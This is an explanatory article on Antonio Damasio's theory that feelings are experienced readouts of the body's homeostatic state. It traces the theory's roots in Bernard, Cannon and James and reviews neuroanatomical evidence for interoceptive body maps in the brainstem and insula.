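# Feelings as experienced readouts of the body's homeostatic state

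## What does the account claim, and what do its terms mean?

The idea that feelings are experienced readouts of the body's homeostatic state is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind about what hunger, pain and well-being are and why animals have them. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, of the University of Southern California, has developed it since the 1990s with Hanna Damasio, Gil Carvalho and other colleagues. Roughly, the theory is that a living body must keep its chemistry and temperature within limits to survive. Its nervous system monitors how well it is doing this and represents the results, and the animal experiences part of what its nervous system represents. Damasio calls those experiences feelings. They are pleasant or unpleasant according to whether the body is doing well or badly. In his recent work, he also claims that consciousness as a whole grows out of them.

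Damasio uses "feeling," "emotion" and "drive" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Thirst is the simplest example.

### Thirst, step by step

Suppose someone walks for hours on a hot day without drinking. They lose more water than salt through sweat and breath, so the concentration of dissolved particles in their blood, called its osmolality, rises too high. Cells lose water when the fluid around them is too concentrated. They depend on the stability of the body's internal fluids and chemistry, which the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard called the internal milieu. Homeostasis means keeping the body's internal conditions within the range that permits survival and good function, and the walker's blood has begun to leave that range.

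The body detects the change in several places. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, list receptors for osmolality in the gut and the liver. They also describe the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that can sense salt in the blood directly because it lacks the blood–brain barrier, the tight vessel lining that shields most of the brain from substances in the blood. The nervous system's sensing of the body's interior is called interoception. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world through vision, hearing, touch, taste and smell, which the walker has not needed so far.

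The nervous system then represents the change using a body map, a pattern of neural activity that represents the state of parts of the body. The word "map" is nearly literal because in several of the brain regions involved, the arrangement of the neurons follows that of the body.

The mapped change sets off a drive, which in Damasio's usage is an innate set of bodily actions that serves a physical need. Here the drive dries the walker's mouth, makes the walker tired and irritable, and reduces the water lost in urine. To reduce that loss, the subfornical organ signals the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, which adjusts the kidneys. The walker does not decide on any of these actions and may not yet have noticed them.

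The drive has now changed the body. The mouth is dry and the limbs are heavy. Interoception registers these conditions as it registered the concentrated blood, and the nervous system maps the body again in its altered state. This second mapping may stay non-conscious. If the walker experiences it, that experience is thirst, which is a feeling. A feeling is the conscious experience of a body state, including a state that a drive or emotion produces.

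The walker drinks, the blood returns to its normal concentration, the map changes to match, and the drive stops. In a 2013 paper that sets out most of this scheme, Damasio and Carvalho name four things that any such loop requires, and feeling is not among them. The four are a stimulus, a neural means of detecting it, sites that coordinate the corrective actions, and a means of detecting that the correction is complete so that the actions can end. Much of the body's regulation, including that of heart rate, hormones and immunity, runs without feeling, and on Damasio's view bacteria and plants live entirely without it. For thirst, though, the unfelt part of the loop is not enough. Kidneys can slow the loss of water, but only drinking replaces it, and the walker has to find water in a landscape that no innate programme could have specified in advance. Damasio thinks the feeling makes a difference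 here.

Thirst is also unpleasant, and the relief of drinking is pleasant. The goodness or badness of a feeling is its valence. Damasio and Carvalho think feelings have valence by their nature, because the body states behind them are already good or bad for the organism. They think sights and sounds have no valence of their own. A stream delights the thirsty walker because the nervous system labels the sight of it with a value that comes from the state of the walker's body.

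### Why emotion and feeling are separate

The remaining term is emotion, which fear can illustrate. The walker sees a bear. This time the stimulus is outside the body and exteroception detects it, but the rest of the process has the same form as before. The heart beats faster and breathing quickens. The adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, blood moves to where the body may need it, sensitivity to pain falls, the face takes on the expression of fear, and attention fixes on the animal. Damasio calls this set of actions an emotion. In his usage, an emotion is an innate set of bodily actions, mostly set off by things perceived or recalled, and is not itself an experience. Interoception registers the racing heart and the other changes, the nervous system maps them, and the experience of the body in that condition is the feeling of fear.

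English uses the same word for an emotion and the feeling of it, just as "hunger" and "thirst" each name both a bodily state and a feeling. Damasio separates the two for practical reasons. An observer with the right instruments can measure an emotion in the walker's pulse, hormones and face, whereas only the walker has access to the feeling. The bodily changes can also occur without the person being conscious of them. In his account, the emotion changes the body first and the feeling follows, as William James had proposed in the nineteenth century.

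Drives and emotions are less sharply separated. Emotions mostly start from something perceived or remembered, but a heart attack or a shortage of air can set off fear from inside the body. Damasio and Carvalho's drives include hunger and thirst, but also libido, play, care of offspring and attachment to mates, which plainly involve other creatures. They list disgust, anger, shame, pride, compassion and admiration among the emotions. Other researchers use "emotion" for all such sets of actions, including drives, so the word may mean something different in their work than in Damasio's.

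"Feeling" also has a narrower meaning in this account than in ordinary English. It excludes touch, which is a form of exteroception, such as feeling the grain of a piece of wood, and judgements, such as feeling that a plan will fail. Either may still set off an emotion that the person then feels.

Damasio's later papers identify a basic class of feelings, called homeostatic feelings, which arise directly from the state of life regulation, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being. Singer and Damasio treat the feelings of emotions as combinations of homeostatic changes too. They describe the feeling of fear as representing a patterned combination of these changes, such as a faster heartbeat and a higher demand for energy, in response to a threat to the body's stability.

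### Five claims

What people call Damasio's theory of feeling is at least five claims, and they can be true or false independently of one another.

1. Feelings represent body states. The main content of thirst, and equally of fear or compassion, is the condition of the body, above all of the organs inside it.
2. The valence of a feeling tracks homeostasis. Bad feelings go with a body drifting out of its proper range, good feelings with one that is working well.
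3. Feelings arose because they improve life regulation. Organisms mapped their bodies before they felt anything, and evolution favoured those that felt as well.
4. Feelings depend chiefly on the brainstem, the old part of the brain that joins it to the spinal cord. The cerebral cortex refines them but does not create them.
5. Feelings are the basis of consciousness. Every other kind of experience is built on the experience of one's own living body.

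The claim about valence has more than one version. Damasio and Carvalho describe valence in terms of the direction and intensity of a deviation from balance. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* restates Damasio's idea in terms of change, so that pleasant feelings register improving chances of survival and reproduction, and unpleasant feelings register worsening ones. The versions differ for the walker halfway through the first glass of water, who is still well outside the healthy range but getting closer to it with every swallow. The walker should feel bad if valence follows the deviation and good if it follows the change.

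The claim about evolution depends on feelings doing something that unfelt maps cannot. Damasio and Carvalho propose that feelings force an animal to attend to its condition and help it learn which circumstances upset its body and which put it right, so that it can anticipate them. In their scheme, a slight disturbance needs little or no correction, a moderate one triggers automatic responses, and a severe one also reaches awareness, which allows voluntary action. Singer and Damasio give the example of an infection, where the feeling of illness lasts as long as the disturbance and grows with its severity. They also think feelings must be conscious to have these effects, since an animal unaware of its thirst could not be guided by it.

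Someone could accept some of the five claims and reject others. Feelings could represent the body accurately while their valence, how pleasant or unpleasant they are, depended on something else, such as how a person's plans were going. Valence could track homeostasis perfectly but be a by-product, with unfelt maps of the body doing all the regulating. If people could not feel without the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the body's interior, the fourth claim, about the brainstem, would be false, but the first three would be unaffected. Someone could also accept the first four claims but deny the fifth, holding that feeling thirsty is one kind of conscious experience among many and plays no special part in producing the others.

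### From feeling to consciousness

Damasio has not always given these claims the same weight. The 2013 paper describes feelings as the lowest level of mind and consciousness and suggests, near its end, that explaining them would help to explain the rest, but most of its argument concerns which brain regions and nerve fibres produce them. It also leaves open what turns a body map into a feeling. According to the paper, the conditions that determine whether a mapped change becomes conscious have not been fully identified, although they probably include the intensity of the change and how awake the organism is.

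Damasio's 2021 book takes a position between that one and the current one. Lundh's (2025) review, which shares the book's title, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, describes the book's three evolutionary stages: being, feeling and knowing. In this scheme, living things first sense and respond, and then animals with nervous systems feel. Consciousness, meaning the experience of owning one's body, feelings and thoughts, belongs to the stage of knowing, and feeling prepares the way for it.

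Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, call homeostatic feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness. They define consciousness as a principal means by which a living organism experiences the state of operations inside its body. On their account, a continuous run of feelings lets an organism experience its own life. If it can also form images of its surroundings, by sight or hearing, combining these images with the feelings gives it a perspective on the world, and the subject who has that perspective is the organism that is felt. Memory, reasoning and language build on this. In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, an essay for general readers, they write that feelings supply the "experiencer", the self to whom everything else in the mind appears.

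The later papers also describe homeostatic feelings as "spontaneously conscious", which makes the question of when a mapped state becomes a felt one less central. They put less weight on mapping alone and more on co-mingling, Damasio's term for the direct mixing of signals from body tissue and from the nerves that sense it. Singer and Damasio write that this mixing turns a shift in osmolality into thirst, without mentioning the drive that came between the two in the 2013 account. It is hard to tell whether they have dropped that step or only shortened the explanation, since they still refer to maps throughout.

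Damasio's 2026 book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, builds an account of the whole mind around the claim about consciousness. According to the neuroscientist David Eagleman's review, *I feel, therefore I am* (2026), the book divides the mind into a perceptual part, a reflective and linguistic part, and a "feeling mind" built on interoception, which continuously gives a positive, neutral or negative value to the contents of the other two. A constant low-level sense of occupying a body, which Damasio calls the feelings of existence, underlies particular feelings such as nausea or relief.

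Damasio plays down the break from his earlier account. Asked in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) whether his account had changed since 2022, he said that it had, because he now understood the mechanism more clearly, but that his work had long linked consciousness and feeling. The subtitle of his 1999 book, *Body and Emotion in the Making of Consciousness*, supports this. He is also more confident than he was, and says the rival view that consciousness comes from the cortex is wrong. He is more guarded at the start of his new book, where he tells readers that most of its ideas rest on established data but that it also includes untested hypotheses, according to Diário de Notícias in *Os heróis silenciosos que deram “coragem” a António Damásio*.

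## Where did the idea come from?

Damasio's account joins two lines of work that began separately in the nineteenth century. Physiologists were finding out how animals keep the inside of the body stable while their surroundings change. Psychologists were arguing about whether an emotion is just the perception of a change in one's own body. Walter Cannon, the Harvard physiologist who coined the word "homeostasis", worked on both questions and rejected the idea that emotions are only perceptions of bodily change.

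### A stable interior

Claude Bernard arrived at the idea of the internal milieu through two decades of work on blood. In lectures published in 1859, he argued that the weather hardly affects the tissues of a higher animal, because they live in the blood much as an embryo lives in the fluids around it, and the blood keeps its own temperature of 38 to 40°C. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, the philosophers Bechtel and Bich trace how this idea grew into the doctrine of his last book (1878), which sorts living things by how far they depend on their surroundings. Life in a seed is latent. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates have an oscillating life, which rises and falls with conditions outside, so a lizard is sluggish on a cold morning. Birds and mammals have what Bernard called a "free and independent life", in which the internal milieu stays stable and the tissues can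 keep working whatever the weather.

Bernard listed water, heat, oxygen and reserves of energy as what the blood of such an animal must maintain. He did not think they stayed exactly the same, and for water he wrote of "relative constancy". He counted thirst among the means of restoring it, so he already gave at least one feeling a part in regulation.

*From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon*, a 2008 history of the concept, follows the idea through the physiologists Henderson and Haldane to Cannon, who named it homeostasis in 1926. He chose a Greek root meaning "similar" over one meaning "same" because the states he had in mind can vary somewhat. In 1929 he illustrated the example of blood sugar with a figure. Blood sugar normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. When it reaches the top of that range, some sugar flows into loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles,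 and the liver and muscles convert some into a storage form, glycogen. When it drops below 70, the body turns glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms begin only at about 45, so Cannon called the range between 45 and 70 the "margin of safety". Above 180, sugar overflows into the kidneys.

Nothing in this example compares a measured value with a target. Bechtel and Bich argue that the idea of homeostasis as a thermostat with a fixed set point comes from the cyberneticists, later theorists of control by feedback, and not from Bernard or Cannon. The difference matters if feelings reflect how well regulation is going. Any departure from a set point is an error, but if the body only has to keep blood sugar within a range, a drift from 90 to 110 isn't a problem that a bad feeling could indicate.

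Cannon also thought of regulation as graded. He noted in 1925 that the body lets some conditions vary within limits, and that more complex responses start only when a condition passes those limits. Damasio later graded disturbances similarly, by severity, and added feeling at the top of the scale.

Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) brought these ideas to general readers. The Spectator's reviewer, in *The Healing Power of Nature* (1932), was struck by how much of the body's defence goes on without our consciousness. He quoted Cannon on temperature. When the body is too hot, the vessels of the skin widen, and if that fails the body sweats or even pants. When it is too cold, the vessels narrow, then adrenaline speeds up the burning of fuel, and finally the body shivers. Cannon ended the book by extending homeostasis to society. Others, including Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer, have since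 objected that his concept leaves out anticipation. Sterling and Eyer proposed replacing it with allostasis.

### Emotion as the perception of the body

William James had a medical degree and taught physiology at Harvard before he moved to philosophy and psychology. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), he argued that the sight of a bear directly sets off trembling and a racing heart, and that our feeling of these changes as they occur is the fear. This reversed the common-sense order, in which we meet a bear, are frightened and run.

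James's main argument is a thought experiment. He asks us to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every sensation of its bodily symptoms. If we remove the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to act from rage, he argues, only a cool judgement that somebody deserves punishment remains. James admitted that some people who tried this said they still felt something, but he thought many of them had misunderstood the task. Even if everyone agreed with him, the exercise would show only what people can imagine. People might be unable to imagine fear without bodily sensations because the two always occur together, and fear could still be more than those sensations.

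William James had better evidence that the body can react first. As a boy of seven or eight, he stirred a bucket of horse's blood with a stick, felt nothing but curiosity, and fainted. This shows that a bodily reaction can come before an emotion, but not that the emotion is the feeling of that reaction.

James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. He set aside the pleasure of a chord or a solved problem, which seemed to him to belong to processes in the nerves themselves. He also did not explain why some bodily changes feel good and others bad. He saw the changes as inherited reactions to things like bears and babies, and did not connect them with how well the body was keeping itself alive. Of the five claims in Damasio's theory, the first, that feelings represent body states, therefore goes back to James, but the second, that their valence tracks homeostasis,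 does not.

James said his theory would be refuted if someone without any sensation, inside or outside the body, still had strong emotions. In a postscript he discussed a possible case, a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who could feel nothing and had the use of only one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame when he soiled his bed and grief over a favourite dish he could no longer taste. His doctor, Adolf Strümpell, added that he quarrelled with the attendants and feared punishment. Strümpell thought the case did not support the theory, but did not positively refute it either. James answered that Strümpell had watched the boy's behaviour and never asked him what he felt. The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether the boy felt emotions, and the same difficulty arose with Cannon's animals.

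The Danish physiologist Carl Lange independently published a similar but narrower theory than James's in 1885. He traced all emotion to the nervous centre that controls the width of the blood vessels. Part of his evidence was that wine, opium and cold showers change people's feelings by changing their bodies. Psychologists soon spoke of the James–Lange theory, though James held that the muscles and skin contributed to emotion and that the viscera, the organs inside the trunk, contributed most.

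### Cannon's five objections

In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, Cannon (1927) set out five objections to the theory, seventeen years after James's death. Friedman (2010) notes in *Feelings and the body*, a review of the theory's history, that Cannon had been James's undergraduate student.

Cannon first cited surgical experiments on animals. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, disconnecting the brain from the heart, lungs, stomach and other organs. One dog still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as plainly as before. Cannon and his colleagues removed the whole sympathetic system, the nerves that drive the body in great excitement, from cats. When a dog barked at them, the cats still hissed, growled, bared their teeth and raised a paw to strike, though their hair no longer stood up. Cannon conceded that there was no real basis for saying whether these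 animals felt anything. In Damasio's terms, he had shown that emotion survives the surgery but had not measured feeling. Sherrington found it hard to believe that a perception could produce angry behavior without an angry feeling, but this was only an intuition about dogs.

Unlike Sherrington's dogs, people with spinal injuries can describe their feelings, and later researchers asked them to. Friedman writes that the results are mixed, with blunted emotion in some patients but not in others. A cut through the spinal cord also leaves many of the signals from body to brain intact, because the vagus nerve bypasses the cord and the blood still circulates. The patients had therefore kept more of the relevant nerves than the dogs, which had lost nearly all of them.

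Cannon's second objection was that very different states produce the same changes in the viscera. He held that the sympathetic system acts as a unit, speeding the heart, halting digestion, widening the pupils and releasing sugar and adrenaline into the blood in both fear and rage. Fever, cold, suffocation and low blood sugar cause most of these changes too. If emotions were perceptions of the viscera, all of these states should feel alike, but they do not.

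Researchers have spent more than sixty years looking for bodily patterns that distinguish one emotion from another. Friedman judges that the overall trend of results supports such patterns for basic emotions, but he calls the question controversial and unresolved. The rest of Cannon's list is easier for Damasio to explain than it was for James. Chill, suffocation and low blood sugar are disturbances of homeostasis that differ in ways Cannon left out of his comparison. The first is a loss of heat, the second a lack of oxygen and the third a lack of fuel. Interoception could distinguish them even if the heart raced equally in all three. This does not help with fear and rage, because whether their bodily states differ is the point in dispute.

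Cannon also thought the viscera were too insensitive to account for the richness of emotional life. He wrote that their nerves may contain only a tenth as many sensory fibres as motor ones, and that surgeons had cut, crushed and burned the gut of conscious patients without causing discomfort. He was wrong about the vagus, in which most fibres run towards the brain, but right that people notice very little of what their organs do. Damasio can accept this, since he thinks much of the body mapping goes unfelt, but the more of it goes unfelt, the less of it can explain why one feeling differs from another.

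The fourth objection was that the organs respond too slowly to produce emotions. Smooth muscle takes about 0.25 to 0.85 seconds to begin responding, depending on the animal, the salivary gland two to four seconds, and the stomach glands about six minutes. People shown pictures of men and women often reacted emotionally within 0.8 seconds, before signals could have travelled to the organs and back. Friedman reports that the order of events has been very hard to test. He cites one study in favour of James, by Damasio and colleagues in 2000, in which people recalled emotional episodes and their bodies changed before they felt the emotion. But recalling the past brings on emotion slowly, so the result does not settle what happens in the first second after a shock.

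Cannon's last objection seems to me the hardest to answer. An injection of adrenaline imitates the bodily changes of strong emotion, so if James was right, emotion should follow. In the 1920s the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected a large number of people with adrenaline. They reported palpitations, trembling, chilliness and a tight throat, and some said they felt "as if afraid" or as if they were about to weep without knowing why, while remaining calm. A minority felt real emotion, usually sorrow, and some of them felt it only after Marañón had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents.

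James could have replied that adrenaline reproduces only part of an emotion's bodily expression. He had written that the whole of it is very difficult to reproduce deliberately, and that imitations feel hollow. But Marañón's patients felt a large change in their bodies, roughly like the one fear brings, without being afraid. In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that bodily arousal determines how strong an emotion is, and the person's understanding of the situation determines which emotion it is. Their theory fits Marañón's patients better than James's does.

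Cannon proposed that emotional feeling comes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, rather than from the viscera. Cats without a cerebral cortex showed fits of rage, which stopped when he and his colleagues removed the lower rear part of the thalamic region. Some patients with damage to the thalamus on one side found a warm test tube intensely pleasant on one side of the body and not on the other. Cannon thought this refuted James's theory, since the heart and gut cannot act on only one side of the body. The finding is less of a problem for a theory about maps of the body, because the brain can represent the two sides differently. James had placed the perception of the body in the cortex. Damasio agrees with him that feelings are perceptions of the body but, like Cannon, looks for their source below the cortex.

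Although Cannon introduced the concept of homeostasis, he rejected the bodily theory of feeling for emotions such as fear and rage. He thought the changes in the organs protected the body's internal chemistry and added little to experience. But he did hold bodily theories of hunger and thirst, the feelings that serve homeostasis most directly. In 1912 he and his student A. L. Washburn recorded the contractions of Washburn's stomach with a swallowed balloon and found that they coincided with hunger pangs. Cannon later explained thirst by dryness of the mouth and throat.

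### What Damasio added

Damasio came to the subject through patients he saw at the University of Iowa who had damage to the front of the brain. They passed intelligence tests and argued rationally but could not run their own lives. In *Feeling Our Emotions*, a 2005 interview with Lenzen, he said tests had shown that they lacked normal emotional reactions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes a patient who spent most of half an hour weighing up two possible dates for an appointment, then accepted at once when Damasio chose one for him.

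The book explains such patients with the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body), which Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel proposed in 1991. The hypothesis holds that when a choice turns out badly, the brain links it with the unpleasant body state that followed. When the person later considers a similar choice, the brain brings back some of that state, and a gut feeling marks the option as bad before any careful reasoning begins. Without these markers, a person has to reason through every option.

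Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara tested this with a card game. Two of the four decks paid more per card but lost money in the long run. Healthy players moved to the safer decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky one. Patients with the frontal damage kept choosing the risky decks and did not sweat beforehand. The results fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that the bodily response guides the choice. The damage might have prevented the patients from judging the risky decks to be bad, and the missing sweat could be a result of that.

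*Descartes' Error* also added what Damasio calls the as-if body loop to James's theory. Normally, the brain alters the body and then maps the result. In the as-if loop, the emotional parts of the brain act directly on the regions that map the body, so that those regions take on the pattern they would have had if the body had changed. Damasio doubted that the resulting feeling was quite like one produced by an actual change in the body. James had come close to the idea when he wrote that an emotion that seems to come before its symptoms is often a "representation of the symptoms". In the 2005 interview, Damasio gave the example of sympathy, in which someone who feels for a sick person re-creates a little of that person's pain internally.

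The loop resolves Cannon's objection about speed, because a simulated change need not wait for the gut. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a feeling without bodily change no longer counts against it. And it complicates the idea that feelings are readouts, because a feeling may represent a condition the body is not in. Damasio told Lenzen that the brain's map of the body is never completely exact and that the brain can ignore pain signals under extreme stress.

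*The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) extended the theory to consciousness. It proposes that the brain continuously maps the organism's state, and that a basic sense of self arises when the brain also represents how that state changes as the organism deals with an object. At the time, Damasio distinguished emotions, feelings, and feelings that the organism knows it has, and he allowed that feelings could occur without consciousness. He has since dropped that idea.

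Damasio joined the two lines of work in *Looking for Spinoza* (2003). He arranged the body's means of regulation in layers, with metabolism, reflexes and immune responses at the bottom, then pain and pleasure, drives, emotions, and feelings at the top. In his account, all of them serve homeostasis, including the emotions, which Cannon had treated separately from hunger and thirst. James had said that we feel our bodies change, and Damasio added that we feel how well the body is keeping itself alive, which gave him a reason why joy is pleasant and sorrow is not. He found a forerunner in the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that the human mind is the idea of the human body. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig was developing a related theory at the time, centered on the insula.

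Damasio's 2003 book defines a feeling as the perception of a certain state of the body together with a certain way of thinking and thoughts on certain themes. This lets him account for Marañón's patients, whose bodies had changed but whose thoughts had not turned to danger or loss. However, it also makes the body's state only part of what a feeling like fear contains.

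## How does the brain map the inside of the body?

If feelings represent body states, signals from the body's interior must reach the brain, and the brain must keep track of where each comes from. Cannon doubted that the organs send enough signals to account for emotion. Anatomists have since traced the nerves in far more detail and describe two main routes to the brain, one through the spinal cord and one through the vagus nerve.

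Suppose the thirsty walker has found water and sits down to lunch with cold hands and aching legs. Signals about the cold and the ache travel mainly through the spinal cord, while signals about the filling stomach travel mainly through the vagus nerve.

### Through the spinal cord

Thin nerve fibres end in almost every tissue of the body and respond to injury, heat, cold, acidity, the state of blood vessels and the chemistry of working muscle. According to *The Brainstem in Emotion*, a 2017 review, they also carry signals for itch and sensual touch. Their cell bodies sit in clusters beside the spine, and their inner ends enter the back of the spinal cord and reach lamina I, the outermost layer of grey matter there.

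Most neurons in lamina I connect only with nearby neurons. The few that send long fibres up to the brain form a main output for pain and temperature signals, as Chisholm, Lo Re and colleagues (2021) point out in *Encoding of cutaneous stimuli by lamina I projection neurons*. Most of these fibres cross to the other side of the body, and many branch, so the same signal reaches several levels of the brain at once. In the lower spinal cord of the rat, most lamina I neurons that reach the thalamus also reach the area around the parabrachial nucleus in the upper brainstem, according to *A quantitative study of brainstem projections from lamina I neurons*.

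*Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, a 2023 review, estimates that in cats 6,000 spinal neurons project to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, while 1,500 project directly to the thalamus. This fits Damasio's view that the brainstem is the main seat of feeling. But A. D. Craig, who traced much of this pathway, argued that the direct route to the thalamus and on to the insula is especially developed in monkeys and humans, so the cat's ratio may not hold for people.

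### Through the vagus

The vagus runs between the brainstem and the heart, lungs, liver and most of the gut. According to Singer and Damasio, 80% of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. As the walker eats, vagal endings in the stomach wall respond directly to the stretch. The vagal endings in the intestine never touch the food, so they detect nutrients indirectly. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* (Wang and Chang, 2023) describes how cells in the gut lining detect sugars, fats and amino acids, then release hormones and other chemicals that excite the nerve.

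The vagal fibres end mainly in the nucleus tractus solitarius, or NTS, a cluster of neurons low in the brainstem. The glossopharyngeal nerve also ends there and brings signals about blood pressure and oxygen from the large arteries of the neck.

Wang and Chang say there are many exceptions to physiologists' general view that the vagus carries signals within the normal range and the spinal nerves carry signs of harm. For example, spinal fibres also carry nutrient signals from the end of the small intestine and affect appetite. The vagus does not supply the bladder, rectum or reproductive organs, so even their everyday signals go through the spinal cord.

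The two-route account is a simplification. *On the Origin of Interoception*, a 2016 review, counts at least three to five routes, and the spinal one uses the second and fifth layers of grey matter as well as the first. Some parts of the brain also sense the blood directly, as the subfornical organ does in thirst.

### From the brainstem to the cortex

The NTS relays signals and also helps control blood pressure. When the pressure rises, the walls of the aorta and the neck arteries stretch, and nerve endings there fire faster. The NTS then excites a neighbouring group of neurons that slows the heart, and acts through another group to relax the blood vessels. As the pressure falls, the endings fire less and these effects weaken. This loop can run without the cortex. The NTS also receives fibres from lamina I, so the spinal and vagal routes begin to merge there.

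The parabrachial nucleus lies higher up, in the pons. It receives signals from the NTS, directly from lamina I, and from the organs of balance. Until the late 1980s researchers knew it mainly as a relay for taste, but they have since connected it with hunger, breathing, circulation, temperature, wakefulness and pain. It sends fibres to the thalamus, hypothalamus, basal forebrain and amygdala. Damasio and Carvalho call the parabrachial nucleus and the neighbouring periaqueductal grey the lowest level at which signals from the whole body can form a single map.

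The periaqueductal grey surrounds a narrow channel of fluid in the midbrain. It receives much the same bodily signals as the parabrachial nucleus, and the two send fibres to each other. Its particular role is to coordinate defence. Electrically stimulating parts of it makes animals freeze or flee, and can also reduce the pain signals passing through the spinal cord.

The hypothalamus receives signals from the NTS and the parabrachial nucleus, and it also responds to hormones in the blood. Ghrelin, which the stomach releases during hunger, excites hypothalamic neurons that promote eating, and leptin from fat tissue inhibits the same neurons. The hypothalamus uses this information to generate drives and controls the pituitary gland and, through it, many of the body's hormones.

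A small region at the back of the thalamus receives lamina I fibres and projects to the insula. Damasio and Carvalho think the insula's maps are more detailed than the brainstem's and let a person tell similar body states apart. The insula also has extensive connections with areas for memory, language and reasoning, so it may be where a feeling becomes something a person can think about.

### What makes it a map

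Neuroscientists usually use the word "map" only when neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places. The best-known example is the strip of cortex for touch, where the neurons for the hand lie next to those for the arm. Damasio uses the word more broadly, for body maps that do not need this order.

In thirst, the changing map of the body started and ended the correction. A signal that rises and falls with the disturbance would be enough for that, as in the control of blood pressure. Damasio and Carvalho add that a map gives the location of the disturbance. This matters because the same stimulus may call for different responses in different places. Water in the stomach is harmless, but water in the larynx has to trigger swallowing or coughing before it reaches the lungs.

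A nervous system can keep track of location without laying it out in space. The vagal neurons that serve different organs lie mixed together in the clusters that contain their cell bodies. Wang and Chang report that the neurons for each organ differ in the genes they express, so the clusters still contain information about location, though it is arranged spatially only in the brainstem.

### The evidence for orderly maps

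In the 2000 study of recalled emotions that Friedman cites in favour of James, Damasio and colleagues also looked for the brain regions involved in feeling. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer, while 41 healthy volunteers relived episodes of sadness, happiness, anger or fear. Reliving these episodes changed activity in the insula, the second somatosensory area, the cingulate cortex, the hypothalamus and the upper brainstem, compared with recalling a neutral episode. As the researchers had predicted, regions that map or regulate the body were involved.

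However, PET blurs activity over several millimetres, which is wider than many brainstem nuclei, and averages it over about a minute. It could show that a region was involved, but not that its neurons formed a map. Several of the regions also produce changes in the body, so some of the activity may have reflected the emotion rather than the feeling of it.

Much better evidence of a map came two decades later, from mice. In *A brainstem map for visceral sensations*, Ran, Boettcher and colleagues (2022) gave neurons in the NTS a protein that glows when a cell is active. They removed part of the cerebellum to expose the brainstem and watched about 2,800 neurons at a time through a microscope. They anaesthetised the mice because the brainstem moved too much in awake animals. The researchers inflated small balloons in the mouth, stomach and three parts of the intestine, and ran water through the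 larynx.

Of the 1,133 neurons that responded in six mice, 1,018 (89.8%) responded to only one organ. When Ran and colleagues cut the vagus below the diaphragm, the responses to stomach stretch disappeared, which confirmed that the vagus carried these signals. Neurons for the same organ were grouped together, and those for organs nearer the head were generally further forward and to the side.

The brain's map of the inside of the body is arranged more by organ than by distance. Stretching the stomach and the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, at points only about 3 millimetres apart activated separate groups of neurons, with centres roughly 60 micrometres apart. The neurons that responded to points 40 and 90 millimetres further down the intestine largely overlapped with the duodenal group. Such a map can distinguish a full stomach from a full intestine but is poor at showing where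 in the intestine a problem lies.

The brain also merges different kinds of signal from the same organ. Of the neurons that responded to glucose in the duodenum, 42.2% also responded to stretching it. Most neurons for the larynx responded to water, strong salt solution and acid alike, which makes sense if all three require the same defence of the airway.

Part of the map's precision comes from inhibition within the NTS. When Ran and colleagues blocked the inhibitory signals with a drug, many neurons that had responded to one organ began responding to two, and the average correlation between responses to different organs rose from −0.12 to 0.42. How the NTS represents one organ also depends partly on the state of another. Stretching the stomach weakened the response to duodenal stretch in 29% of the neurons that responded to the duodenum alone.

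The experiment covered only the gut and upper airway, not the heart, lungs or blood chemistry. The wiring also looks less orderly than the responses. *A multidimensional coding architecture of the vagal interoceptive system*, another mouse study from 2022, traced 11 vagal pathways, each defined by organ, tissue layer and type of stimulus. Each pathway reached several brainstem regions, and most regions received several pathways. Tracing the pathways separately gave no clearer map than tracing whole organs. Much of the order that Ran and colleagues saw probably arises inside the NTS.

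The evidence for a single map of the whole body in the parabrachial nucleus and periaqueductal grey is weaker. Tracing studies show that the spinal and vagal routes converge there, but their signals could just as well be mixed together as kept side by side. To show that these regions have an orderly layout of the whole body, researchers would need recordings like those of Ran and colleagues, made while stimulating many organs in the same animal.

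Other studies in mice show which higher regions respond to signals from the body, but not whether those regions are arranged as a map of it. In *Paraventricular thalamic neurons respond to vagus nerve activation and modulate anxious behavior* (2026), researchers stimulated the left vagus nerve through an implanted electrode for three hours, then counted neurons containing c-Fos, a protein that marks recent activity. Counts rose in the NTS, parabrachial nucleus, periaqueductal grey, prefrontal cortex and part of the thalamus, but not in the insula or amygdala. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state* (2023), researchers used light to pace the hearts of mice. Similar markers rose in the brainstem, prefrontal cortex and insula, but not in the areas for vision and hearing. The brainstem responded in both experiments and the insula in only one. This is only weak support for Damasio's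 emphasis on the brainstem, because c-Fos can miss low levels of activity and an electrode on the vagus excites fibres from many organs at once.

The best direct evidence about the human insula comes from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons place electrodes in the brain to find where seizures begin. In the preprint *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) passed small currents through such electrodes in 50 patients and asked what they felt. The researchers counted a sensation only if it recurred when they repeated the stimulation, grew stronger as the current increased and did not occur during sham trials. Stimulation produced sensations at 67% of sites in the back half of the insula and 32% in the front half.

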